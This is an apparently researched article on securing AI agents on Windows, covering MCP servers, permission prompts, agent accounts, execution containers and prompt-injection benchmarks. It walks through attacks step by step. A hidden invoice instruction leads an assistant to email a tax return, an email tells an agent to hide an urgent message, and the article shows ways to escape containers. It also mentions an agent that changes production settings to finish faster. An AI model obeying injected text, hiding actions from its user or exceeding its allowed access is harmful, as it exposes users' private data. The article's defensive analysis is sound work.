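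Rules written in advance should reduce this work. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an AI model allowed some actions and left the rest to the participant. The remaining participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

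| Result | Approve every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, but the time they saved was too small to be statistically reliable. They also blocked less. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 by hand.

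Part of the high approval rate may be a selection effect. Participants who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. This can't explain the whole result, because the group also blocked fewer excess actions when Yan counted the automatic refusals. The experiment was also limited because participants had no real money or messages at stake and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group. The difference from automated review was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, the results are a warning about the "ask" option in Windows Settings, which probably appeals to cautious users but protects them only if they read each prompt carefully.

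General rules also require a way to decide which tools they cover. Yan built an MCP proxy in which Claude Sonnet 5 read each tool's description and assigned the tool to categories. In simulations of a "never" rule, the proxy missed 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. None of the tools had deliberately misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

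Rules about exact tools and arguments avoid this guesswork but are harder to write. Among the systems Yan describes, Progent generates rules for tools and their arguments, Conleash reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments, and AgentBound gives each MCP server a list of permissions. Most people who want their files sorted won't write such rules. Sharma and Shah call writing Linux security policies complex and error-prone, and they recommend generated policies with testing and safe defaults. If an agent's model generates the policy, it should do so before it reads any of the user's files, so that an instruction hidden in them can't widen the limits.

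The system can also reduce the number of prompts without more rules by limiting what the agent can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a report by Anthropic that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Automatic approval is safe only if the sandbox's limits are set correctly.

Windows could make a modest improvement by asking for separate approval before an agent first uses any of the File Explorer server's destructive tools. Users would not have to write anything, because Microsoft already labels six of the server's 11 tools as destructive. An assistant that only searches for documents would have no permission to move or edit them, and the sorting job would need one extra prompt. For servers from other companies, Windows would need to check the labels itself, because a dishonest publisher could mark a destructive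 tool as harmless.

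## Separate accounts, sessions and containers

After a user approves a server, what the server can do depends on how Windows contains it. In the sorting job, Windows contains the File Explorer server by running it under a separate account, but the assistant that calls it normally runs uncontained, with the user's own rights. If the assistant also has a built-in tool for running commands, a hidden instruction could lead it to use that tool, and the limits on the server would not restrict those commands. Containing only the assistant is also insufficient, because an uncontained server can still open the user's files when the assistant calls it.

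Windows has separate features for these two jobs. The registry runs servers in agent sessions, and Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) can contain an agent or the code it generates.

### What a contained server can reach

An agent account is a Windows account for software that acts on the user's behalf. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), it is a standard account, so it has no administrator rights even if the user does. An agent session is the separate logon session in which that account's programs run.

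The ordinary Windows permission check then does most of the work, because it uses the agent account's token instead of the user's. Files in a user's home folder normally don't list the agent account, so a contained server can't open them. Microsoft documents these limits for a contained server:

| Resource | Access |
|---|---|
| The user's files | Only some, and only after the user agrees |
| The user's settings and saved credentials | No |
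| Apps and windows the user has open | No |
| Running programs that change the user's session | No |
| The internet | Yes |
| The agent account's own files and settings | Yes |
| Running programs inside the agent session | Yes |

These limits would stop some of the attacks on tool descriptions. In the `security_check` example, a poisoned description contained instructions for the agent to read the user's private SSH key with an ordinary file tool. If that tool belonged to a contained server, the call should fail, because the key is normally in a hidden folder that the agent account can't open.

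A hostile server could still download a program, run it in the agent session and use the PC to attack other computers. It's unclear whether "the internet" in Microsoft's list includes other devices on the home network, such as a storage drive without a password.

Some of the user's work may also be less private than the table implies. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), agent accounts can open any folder that is open to all authenticated users, such as the Public folders. Folders that people create directly on the `C:` drive usually inherit this access, so a programmer who keeps code in `C:\src` may be sharing it with every contained server, without any prompt.

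The limits seem to conflict with what some of the built-in servers do. According to Microsoft's documentation, all the servers Windows provides run contained, but Origin's list includes servers whose names suggest that they arrange windows, read what is on the screen and change settings. Either Windows makes exceptions for these servers, or they work only on the agent's own desktop. Exceptions seem more likely, because a magnifier would be of little use on a desktop that nobody is viewing.

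### Why bundles need reduced protections

Unpackaged MCP bundles have no package identity, so Windows can't contain them. They run through the registry only when "Reduce protections for agent connectors" is turned on. They then run in the user's own session, where they can read browser data and SSH keys like any other program.

Packaged servers always run contained in the preview, even with this setting on. A contained server can't control a drawing program the user already has open, for example, because it can't reach the program's window. Microsoft tells developers who need the user's session to distribute their server unpackaged, which means giving up the package signature as well as containment. To run that server, users then have to reduce protections for every bundle on the PC. A permission for a single, signed server to enter the user's session would be safer, but the preview doesn't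 have one.

### Agent workspace and its six folders

Agent workspace is the contained space where an agent account works. In the preview, it is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, and the registry's servers run there by default. Agents can run there too. Copilot Actions, an experimental Microsoft feature that clicks and types in apps as a person would, works on the agent's desktop so that the user can do something else at the same time.

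An administrator has to turn on the workspace with the "Experimental agentic features" setting, which enables it for every user of the PC. Agents can then request read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview builds, turning on the setting was enough to give agents access to these folders. Since December 2025, Windows has asked the user for permission by default and offered a choice for each agent (always, ask every time or never).

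That choice covers all six folders together, so a user who wants an assistant to tidy Downloads must also let it read and change Documents, where many people keep tax returns and passport scans. Under Microsoft's own principles for agents, published on the same page, permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound". Lasting access to six folders for a job in one folder does not meet that standard.

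Still, the boundary protects some of the data an attacker would most want, such as saved passwords and email messages, which browsers and email programs mostly keep in other parts of the user's profile. Users can protect documents in the same way by moving them to a new folder beside Documents instead of inside it. Moving the whole Documents folder to another drive wouldn't help, because Microsoft counts a relocated folder as the same known folder.

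The separation has practical drawbacks. An agent in the workspace can use apps installed for all users, but not those installed only for the current user. A browser it opens will normally start without the user's logins, because these belong to the user's account. In the preview, the PC doesn't sleep while Copilot has an active conversation, and someone who tries to shut it down may see a warning that another person is still using it. On some company PCs, Windows also leaves behind profile folders for agent accounts after the agent finishes.

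### One file permission for every server

Windows grants the host access to the six folders, and every local server that the host uses then has that access too. A server can request file access by declaring it in its package, but the host's other servers get the same access without declaring anything.

Microsoft doesn't explain why it chose this design. The simplest explanation is that a host's servers share one agent account, and Windows adds that account to the folders' permission lists. If so, the servers can probably also read one another's files in that account's profile. A server that saved an access key for an email service there would expose the key to the others.

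Suppose a user's assistant has ten local servers from the registry. One is the File Explorer server. The other nine come from different companies, do things like convert currencies, and don't need the user's files. The user starts the sorting job, sees a request for file access and chooses "Allow always". All ten servers can now read and change everything in the six folders.

Assume that each server has a 2% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are honest is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 82%. The chance that at least one is hostile is therefore

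1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

If Windows had granted access only to the File Explorer server, the chance would be 2%, and realistically lower because Microsoft makes that server. With 20 servers, the chance rises to 33%.

The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true rate for this registry. The servers also may not be independent. If one company made all ten, they would probably all be honest or all be hostile, and the chance that at least one is hostile would stay near 2%. But the calculation shows why a user can't judge the request for file access by looking only at the server that prompted it.

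If the currency converter is the hostile one, a tax return could leave the PC like this:

1. A week after the sorting job, the user asks the assistant to convert a price. The host starts the currency server through `odr.exe`.
2. The server returns the correct amount. In the background, its code searches Documents for file names containing "tax".
3. Windows lets it open the file, because the user gave the assistant access to the folder.
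4. The server uploads the file to its maker's web address. Windows allows this because contained servers can use the internet.

The attack needs no prompt injection, and the file never reaches the model. The MCP proxy wouldn't detect the theft because it handles only the messages between host and server, not the server's own file reads and uploads. Those messages would show one successful currency conversion. A valid signature and an unchanged tool list wouldn't prevent the theft either, because the server's own code carries it out.

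Blocking either the file access or the internet access would stop this server. The File Explorer server can move files without the internet, and the converter can fetch exchange rates without the user's documents. If Windows let users grant files and internet access to each server separately, few servers would need both permissions. Two hostile servers could still cooperate by passing a file through the agent account's own folder, but an attacker would have to get both servers onto the same PC.

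Until Microsoft changes this, a cautious user can do file work in one host with very few servers and choose "Never allow" for files in every other host. Permissions don't carry over from one agent to another, so this keeps the converter away from the documents. But no assistant can then do a task that needs both the documents and the converter, such as adding up foreign receipts in the Downloads folder and converting the total.

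### Policies for agents and their code

Agent sessions protect the user from servers but offer little protection from a coding agent that writes a script and runs it without calling a registered server. Developers can use MXC to contain such a script, a plug-in, a tool or the whole agent.

The program that starts the container gives MXC a policy, which is a list of the files, network destinations and other resources that the code may use. Windows or another operating system then enforces it. The contained code can't change the policy, however persuasive the reason that a model gives for needing more access. Microsoft's *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) illustrates this with the coding agent that updates a website: it has to edit the site's code and read the production server's settings, but it must not change those settings. A policy for it could look like this:

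```js
{
  filesystem: {
    readwritePaths: ['C:\\agent\\website'],
    readonlyPaths: ['C:\\agent\\tools', 'C:\\agent\\server-config']
  },
  network: { egress: { default: 'deny' } },
  timeoutMs: 30_000
}
```

The agent's code can change files in the `website` folder and read the two other folders, but it can't make outgoing network connections. MXC stops it after 30 seconds. The network and time limits follow the version 1.0 example in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). The name `readwritePaths` comes from the preview version, so a developer should check it against the current documentation.

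A policy this strict will break some ordinary work. The agent can't download a missing JavaScript package or send its changes to GitHub, and a long build will time out. Millward reports that when a task is blocked, agents that support MXC can explain the problem or request more access. This is useful, but the requests bring back the prompts that users learn to accept.

Limits like these have to hold even when nobody has attacked the agent. Microsoft warns that the agent in the website example may decide that changing the server's settings is the fastest way to complete the task, and break the live site by doing so.

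How much the policy protects depends on which parts of the agent run inside the container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement for coding agents in which the agent runs in the user's session, and its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. This keeps the agent convenient to use, but its main program still has the user's rights. If that program also gives the model a way to run commands outside the container, or lets the model write the policy, a misled agent can avoid the limits. Putting the whole agent in a container removes this weakness, but the policy then has to allow many more files and services.

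An agent can also escape the container through the writable folder. An agent confined to `website` can edit the site's build script, which the programmer may later run outside the container. It could also add a server to an MCP configuration file in the project. Some hosts read such files and start the programs they list, which is how the CurXecute flaw in Cursor worked. It is safest to give the agent a disposable copy of the project and review its changes before merging them.

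MXC would also suit the sorting job. A host could run a file server in a container that can write only to Downloads and has no network access. This would be more restrictive than the registry's agent session, which gives access to six folders and the internet. The host would have to install the server beforehand, because a command such as `npx` may need the network to fetch it.

### How Windows enforces a policy

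MXC's basic form of containment on Windows uses app containers, an existing Windows feature for isolating apps. Windows lets a program in an app container open a file only if the file's permissions allow both the user's account and the container. MXC uses the policy to decide which files and folders the container can access.

Every system uses the same policy format but enforces it differently. During the preview, Microsoft noted in MXC's code repository that Windows didn't yet support lists of forbidden paths or filtering by network host. Yet *Containing AI Agents at the OS Level*, dipjyoti's tutorial on the same preview, included policies that relied on both. One allowed connections only to `api.github.com`, and a reader who copied it to a Windows PC might have wrongly believed that the limit was in force.

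Microsoft also warned that some of the policies its preview software generated were too permissive, and that nobody should yet treat MXC as a security boundary. Version 1.0 may have fixed these problems, but a developer can check the important limits in a few minutes by running a harmless program that tries to read a forbidden file and open a forbidden web address. CodeReport Global recommends testing on the exact system where the agent will run and refusing to start the agent if the required protection is missing. It also repeats a warning about MXC's audit mode, which helps developers diagnose problems but turns off the sandbox's protection, so an agent would run without that protection if the mode were left on by accident.

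### What was available in October 2026

MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, with version 1.0 of its software for programs written in Rust, .NET and Node.js. Process isolation on Windows requires Windows 11 24H2 or later. MXC also has process containers for macOS and Linux. According to Millward, the agents that supported MXC at release included OpenClaw and Replit, as well as Codex and GitHub Copilot.

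The stronger forms of containment were less settled. CodeReport Global lists micro-virtual machines as experimental, but doesn't make clear whether the Windows sessions and Linux containers it also lists are experimental too. Microsoft classed both sessions and Linux containers as experimental in the preview version of the MXC repository, and sessions required a Windows Insider build. Linux containers are also a Windows feature separate from MXC, and *WSL containers is now generally available on Windows 11* (2026) announced that feature's general availability in late September. Controls for companies followed the October release. By 20 November, Nair (2026) had described policies for Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*.

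### Choosing between the types

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains what each type of isolation is for. Process isolation keeps the code in the user's own session and is fast enough for a coding agent that runs a small test after every edit. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard, so the agent can't send fake clicks to the user's apps or show a false password window on the user's desktop. MXC's first version of session isolation has no interactive desktop, so it suits background jobs but not an agent that works by clicking.

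A micro-virtual machine runs its own small operating system on a hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Process and session isolation both depend on the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw could let code escape from either. Code in a micro-virtual machine would also have to get past the hypervisor. Microsoft says it wants this extra barrier because language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

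Linux containers are for agents whose tools run on Linux. Windows 365 for Agents separates the agent further by running it on a disposable PC in Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft describes the relative speed of these options but gives no start-up times, so the costs in this table are only a rough ranking.

| Type | What separates the code from the user's data | Start-up cost | What may stop working |
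|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Extra permission checks on a process in the user's session | Lowest | Tools that need files or sites missing from the policy |
| Session isolation | A separate account, desktop and clipboard | Low | Tasks that need the user's open apps or logins |
| Linux container | A Linux system running under Windows | Moderate | Windows programs |
| Micro-virtual machine | A hypervisor and a separate small system | Moderate | Programs missing from the small system; PCs without virtualisation |
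| Cloud PC | A different computer | Highest | Offline work, and direct access to local files |

dipjyoti places Linux containers above micro-virtual machines in strength. That order is doubtful when one PC runs several agents. Containers normally share a Linux kernel, so a flaw in it could let one agent reach another's data, whereas each micro-virtual machine has its own kernel.

The ranking is also a poor guide to how well a particular policy protects the user's data. A process container that can write to one folder and has no network access would stop the theft of the tax return, while a separate session with access to six folders and the internet wouldn't, even though it isolates the code more thoroughly in other ways. Even a virtual machine doesn't protect a folder that the user has shared with it. For most desktop jobs, limiting the code to a few folders and blocking network access will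 probably matter more than the type of container. The stronger types are worth using when the code comes from strangers and might attack the operating system itself.

Start-up time matters less for an agent that works for hours. MXC lets a host create a long-lived container once, run many commands in it and delete it at the end. Each command runs with whatever earlier ones left behind, so a malicious file from one task can affect the next. A host can avoid this by using a new container for each task.

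None of the types controls what an agent does with an online account. If a coding agent has a GitHub access key and permission to connect to GitHub, the container can't distinguish an ordinary update from the deletion of a project, because both are encrypted messages to the same address. The user has to limit the agent's access at GitHub, by giving it a key that can change only one project and can't delete it.

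## Hidden instructions that misuse permitted tools

A narrower access key limits the damage an agent can do on GitHub, but some jobs need broad permissions. An assistant that handles invoices has to read private documents and send email. An attacker who gets the assistant to read malicious text may be able to exploit both permissions without installing anything on the PC. The attack can use only genuine programs and actions the user has allowed.

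### From an invoice to an outgoing message

Suppose a user has the File Explorer server and a well-known company's mail server, both from the Windows registry, and has chosen "always allow" for both servers and for file access. The user asks the assistant to add up the month's invoices in Downloads and email the total to an accountant. One invoice comes from an attacker posing as a supplier. It contains an instruction in small white text for AI assistants to send last year's tax return to a "verification" address before processing the invoice.

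If the model follows that text, the job runs like this:

| Step | What happens | What the Windows checks can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant requests the invoice's text | An approved host, an approved server and a permitted folder |
| 2 | The File Explorer server returns the text, with the hidden instruction | An ordinary result from a signed server |
| 3 | The assistant finds and reads the tax return in Documents | The same server and another permitted folder |
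| 4 | The assistant emails the tax return to the attacker | An approved mail server, a valid call and a permitted internet connection |
| 5 | The assistant emails the total to the accountant | The same as in step 4 |
| 6 | The assistant gives the user the correct total | Nothing, because this step uses no tool |

Steps 4 and 5 differ only in the address and the contents of the message. The signature on the File Explorer server doesn't cover the documents it reads, and the consent record has no field for the purpose of a call. Containment doesn't help either, because file permission applies to all six folders and the mail server needs internet access.

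In this attack, the stolen file passes through the model and the MCP proxy, whereas the hostile currency converter bypassed both. Software that compared each message with the user's request could therefore stop the theft, but none of the documented Windows checks makes that comparison. A poisoned tool description could carry the same instruction, but an invoice is easier to deliver because the user doesn't have to install a server.

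The user may also never find out that an attack happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a marketing email tells an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Marking an email as read is a harmless operation that few people would want to confirm every time.

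### Instructions on the screen

Some agents work from screenshots instead of tool results, so any text in a window can reach the model, including a chat message, an advertisement or a comment in a shared document. *VPI-Bench* tests this risk with 306 cases on five widely used platforms. In each case, instructions on the screen are meant to make an agent leak data or take unauthorised actions.

Checks outside the model have less information about agents that click on the screen. A call to a mail tool contains the recipient's address, but a click contains only a screen position. To judge the click, a check would also have to interpret the screen, and the attacker's text might mislead the check as well as the model.

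### Microsoft's warning and the reaction

When Microsoft announced the desktop version of Copilot Actions on 16 October 2025, it warned that malicious content in documents or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and cause "unintended actions like data exfiltration or malware installation". Data exfiltration means sending data off the computer without permission, as in the invoice example. An agent might install malware if it followed a download link in a document and had a tool for running programs.

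The same warning appears on the support page for the experimental agent features, and it drew wider attention in November, when the preview began to reach Windows Insiders. In Ars Technica's coverage, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont compared the feature to Office macros, which are small programs inside documents. Microsoft had warned users about macros for decades, but macro attacks continued. In 2022 it started blocking macros in files from the internet by default, which protected people who ignored the warnings.

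Microsoft kept the warning when it updated the support page on 5 December. It is unclear whether the criticism influenced the file-access prompts that arrived that month. The prompts wouldn't stop the invoice attack, because the user has to grant file access for the invoices, and that access also covers Documents.

### Attempted and completed attacks

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested these attacks on whole desktops. One of them, *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025), has 150 tasks covering deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and harmful behaviour by the model itself. The tasks run in OSWorld, a virtual computer for testing agents. Agents followed basic injections about 20% of the time, according to Papernotes' summary of the study.

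*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, which connects an OSWorld machine running Ubuntu Linux to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service. In each test, the user requests an ordinary task that needs information from one of these services, such as installing software by following a forum post. The attacker has added text claiming that another step must come first, for example deleting a security folder or sending out a private file. The attacker can write only where an ordinary user of the service could. Nine ordinary tasks, 24 harmful goals and four combinations of wording give 864 tests.

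A script checked the systems afterwards to see whether the harm had occurred, and a language model judged from the record of the agent's actions whether the agent had tried to cause it. The researchers ran each test three times and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded. In the main experiment, the agent started on the page that contained the attack.

| Agent | Attempted the harmful goal | Completed it |
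|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, if the user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, if the user stops it when prompted | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The gap between attempts and successes was widest for file theft, which takes many steps. In the forum tests, GPT-4o tried to steal files 88% of the time and never succeeded. A more skilful agent that followed the hidden instructions as often would have completed some of these attacks.

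Liao and colleagues took 50 tests in which attacks had worked especially well and had each agent do the whole task from the start, including finding the page containing the injection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 50% of the attacks and often failed because it got lost. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely got lost and completed 83%. Its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised the injection in 25 of the 50 tests and completed the attack in the other 25. Because of how the tests were chosen, these rates are higher than they would be across ordinary work.

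### Results from 2026

The largest test so far is the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final answer. Participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew which action they needed, so they had an easier task than most real attackers.

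The attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate was 4.8% against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen and 2.5% against coding agents. The rate varied much more between individual models. Among agents that operated a screen, attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% against Claude Opus 4.5.

Those models are all old now, and Anthropic has since published results from a harder test of screen-operating agents, in which an automated attacker called Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's report on that model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The other figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). All the models used extended thinking, which lets them reason before they act.

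| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached at least once | The same, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.8% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The improvement is large, even if the attacker or the scenarios changed somewhat after the test of Opus 4.6. The roughly 15 attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 all came from a single scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked, so the model's average understates its weakness there. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that this successor to Opus 5 did at least as well on every injection test, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant.

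Some models from other developers are more vulnerable. Anthropic also ran 1,130 attacks from a later competition, which covered coding, tool use and screens. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested the others through public services that may have included extra safeguards.

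A model can also resist every attack in a fixed set but fail against new ones. In *SIR*, Xiong, He and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 50 RedTeamCUA tasks. Hand-written attacks never worked, but an automated attacker that learned from its failures had a success rate of 8% at first and 28% after three rounds of feedback.

An agent that resists injected text can still cause harm during an innocent job. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* tested agents on 300 tasks in which the user's request was harmless and the danger came from the surroundings or the result. Most agents caused the harm more than 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73.0% of tasks when working alone and 92.7% when working in a team of agents, where splitting up the work hid its purpose. In these tests, safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps and seldom later. This is a concern for document attacks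 because an agent may open the malicious file halfway through a long job.

### Training the model and scanning its input

Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over text in documents and web pages. This can work well, as the results for Opus 5 show, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how the developer does the training. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained specifically for this, still followed the malicious instructions in about half of the 50 high-risk RedTeamCUA tests. Liao and colleagues also tried telling two agents in their system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) to look out for injections, but attacks still succeeded near 50% of the time.

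Hosts can add protection by scanning documents before the model reads them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two Microsoft techniques for handling untrusted text. Spotlighting marks the text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, but the model can still follow instructions in the marked text. Prompt Shields scans for malicious instructions and works with Microsoft Defender for Cloud, so an application can block a document instead of passing it to the model, which could stop the attack in the invoice example at step 2.

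Defender for Cloud protects applications that companies build and run. It is separate from the Defender antivirus in Windows, so a PC running the antivirus doesn't necessarily scan what a local assistant reads. The assistant's developer would have to add a scanner or connect to one.

Scanners miss attacks because injections are written in ordinary language. A sentence like "send the signed form to this address" could be a legitimate part of an invoice. Liao and colleagues tested two scanning systems, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, and the best version detected only 30% of the injections. They did not test Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which may do better or worse.

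Anthropic's scanners, which it calls probes, inspect tool results before the model acts on them. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, they reduced the success rate of attacks from 7.1% to 5.1% but didn't reduce the number of scenarios that attackers eventually breached. They helped more with coding, where the rate fell from 7.0% to 2.1%. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with its old ones and 1.4% with improved ones.

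### Confirmation before sensitive actions

A host can require the user's approval before an agent sends a message, installs a program or deletes a file. Microsoft's promises about approval aren't entirely consistent. Microsoft's goal, according to its support page, is for users to approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken". But according to the October announcement, Copilot Actions "may request" additional approval for sensitive steps, which leaves Microsoft or the agent to decide which steps are sensitive. The "Allow always" setting for files also conflicts with the goal.

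Tests of Operator give the clearest measurement of how much user confirmation can help. Operator asks the user before critical actions, and a separate check alerts the user when it detects an injection. In the 50 complete jobs, Operator carried out 21 attacks when it had permission to continue regardless and five when the researchers assumed that the user would stop it. Most of the benefit came from the injection alert, which accounted for 30 of the blocked attacks, while the ordinary permission request accounted for only three.

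Users can't be relied on to stop the agent. In Yan's experiment with permission prompts, people who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of those that went beyond their request. A prompt also needs to show facts that the attacker can't rewrite. If the model writes the explanation, the hidden instruction can influence it too, and the user might read that the assistant is "verifying the invoice with the supplier". Ordinary code in the host should instead show the recipient's address and the attached file names, taken directly from the tool call. The user would then have a fair chance of noticing that the agent is about to send a tax return to a stranger.

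### Keeping data away from decisions

Training, scanning and prompts all depend on a model or a person recognising an attack. Developers can instead design the agent so that text from a document can't determine its actions. Microsoft's FIDES does this with information flow control, which labels each piece of data by its source and restricts where that data may go.

An agent built on this principle could handle the invoices as follows:

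1. The system labels the user's request as trusted and the contents of all files as untrusted.
2. A planning model reads only the request. It plans to open the invoices, add up the amounts and email the total to the accountant.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads each invoice and may return only a number.
4. Ordinary code adds the numbers and inserts the total in the message. It takes the accountant's address from the user's contacts and refuses any other recipient.

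The second model may still follow the hidden instruction, but it can't open the tax return or send an email. This prevents the theft, however persuasive the text is. The worst the model can do is return a wrong number, which could still cost the user money.

PYMNTS describes the protection in FIDES as deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules and the same inputs always give the same decision. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the rules apply to every way data can leave the agent. If the planning model can read the invoice directly, or the agent has another tool that can send data, the attacker may be able to bypass the rules.

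The approach suits jobs that the agent can plan in advance. It works fairly well for the sorting job, because the second model could choose each file's type from a short list such as "invoice", "letter" and "photo". It is much harder to apply when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. In RedTeamCUA, people ask agents to install software by following a forum post, so the post has to influence which commands run. A strict system would refuse the job or ask the user to approve each command, while a looser one would allow the commands and perhaps the attacker's extra step as well.

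Screenshots are also hard to handle because one image can contain the user's own notes next to a stranger's message. The system would have to label parts of the image or treat the whole screen as untrusted. If the whole screen were untrusted, an agent that works by clicking could do very little without approval.

### Whether a robust model is enough

The case for relying on the model became stronger in 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and saying this is more exciting than its other test scores. Unlike fixed rules, a robust model can use context. If a forum post about installing a program includes a request for a private file, the model may recognise that the installation doesn't require the file and follow only the genuine steps. It also protects users whose host wasn't specially designed to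 prevent such attacks, without interrupting them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in auto mode, which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without these safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. Attackers breached Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. So even Anthropic, which has the best published results, adds protection outside the model. The test covered browsers in Anthropic's own product, not other companies' assistants on a Windows desktop.

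Dziemian and colleagues argue for building limits into the design of the whole system. In their competition, successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, which suggests participants weren't running out of ideas. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, with only small changes. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the others. An attacker can therefore develop a text against one strong model and use it on many weaker ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

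A check that runs outside the main model may still rely on case-by-case classification. Auto mode's classifier, for example, can block a dangerous call that the model has issued, but it can also misclassify one. A fixed limit, such as a rule that email may go only to the accountant, applies whether or not anyone recognises the attack.

The argument for fixed limits is stronger for the Windows registry because Windows doesn't choose the model. The same File Explorer server may receive calls from a host that uses Opus 5.5 and a host that uses a much weaker model, and the consent record doesn't distinguish between them. Fixed limits make most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data out, running downloaded programs and overwriting files. In the invoice example, a limit on recipients would protect the tax return whichever model the host used, but the user would still depend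 on the model to get the total right.

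## Inventories, company policy and logs

An administrator who wants to limit what agents do on company PCs first has to know which agents and servers are there. The Windows registry is incomplete because it lists only servers that someone registered. For example, it omits the WinGet server in a VS Code configuration file and any server that a coding agent starts by itself. Companies therefore combine the registry with other lists, but the lists rarely match.

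### Why one company saw both 122 and 5

*Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes a reader's attempt to count the MCP servers in an organisation. The Copilot connectors page in the Microsoft 365 admin center listed 122 MCP connections. Microsoft's Security Dashboard for AI and the matching page in Microsoft Defender each listed only five MCP servers.

The larger number came from a catalogue of Copilot connectors, which let Microsoft's Copilot fetch data from other services. Microsoft turns on the connectors it publishes unless an administrator disables them or limits them to certain groups. The number includes connectors even if nobody has ever used them. The smaller number covered only servers that Defender had already discovered and classified. Both numbers could be correct, and both could omit servers listed in configuration files on employees' PCs.

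Administrators can use Defender for Endpoint, the version of Defender that companies install on their computers, to find many agents and the MCP servers listed in their settings. Global Secure Access, a feature of Microsoft's identity service Entra, can log MCP traffic on the network. It recognises remote servers by their use of the protocol, so it can find private ones that no catalogue contains. It misses local servers that communicate through standard input and output, because their messages never leave the PC.

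This table shows where four typical servers should appear.

| Server | Windows registry | Copilot connector list | Entra traffic log | Defender's list of local agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File Explorer server | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| WinGet server set up in VS Code | No | No | No | Probably, if a supported agent uses it |
| Remote server set up in Cursor | No | No | Yes, once someone uses it | Probably |
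| Copilot connector that nobody uses | No | Yes | No | No |

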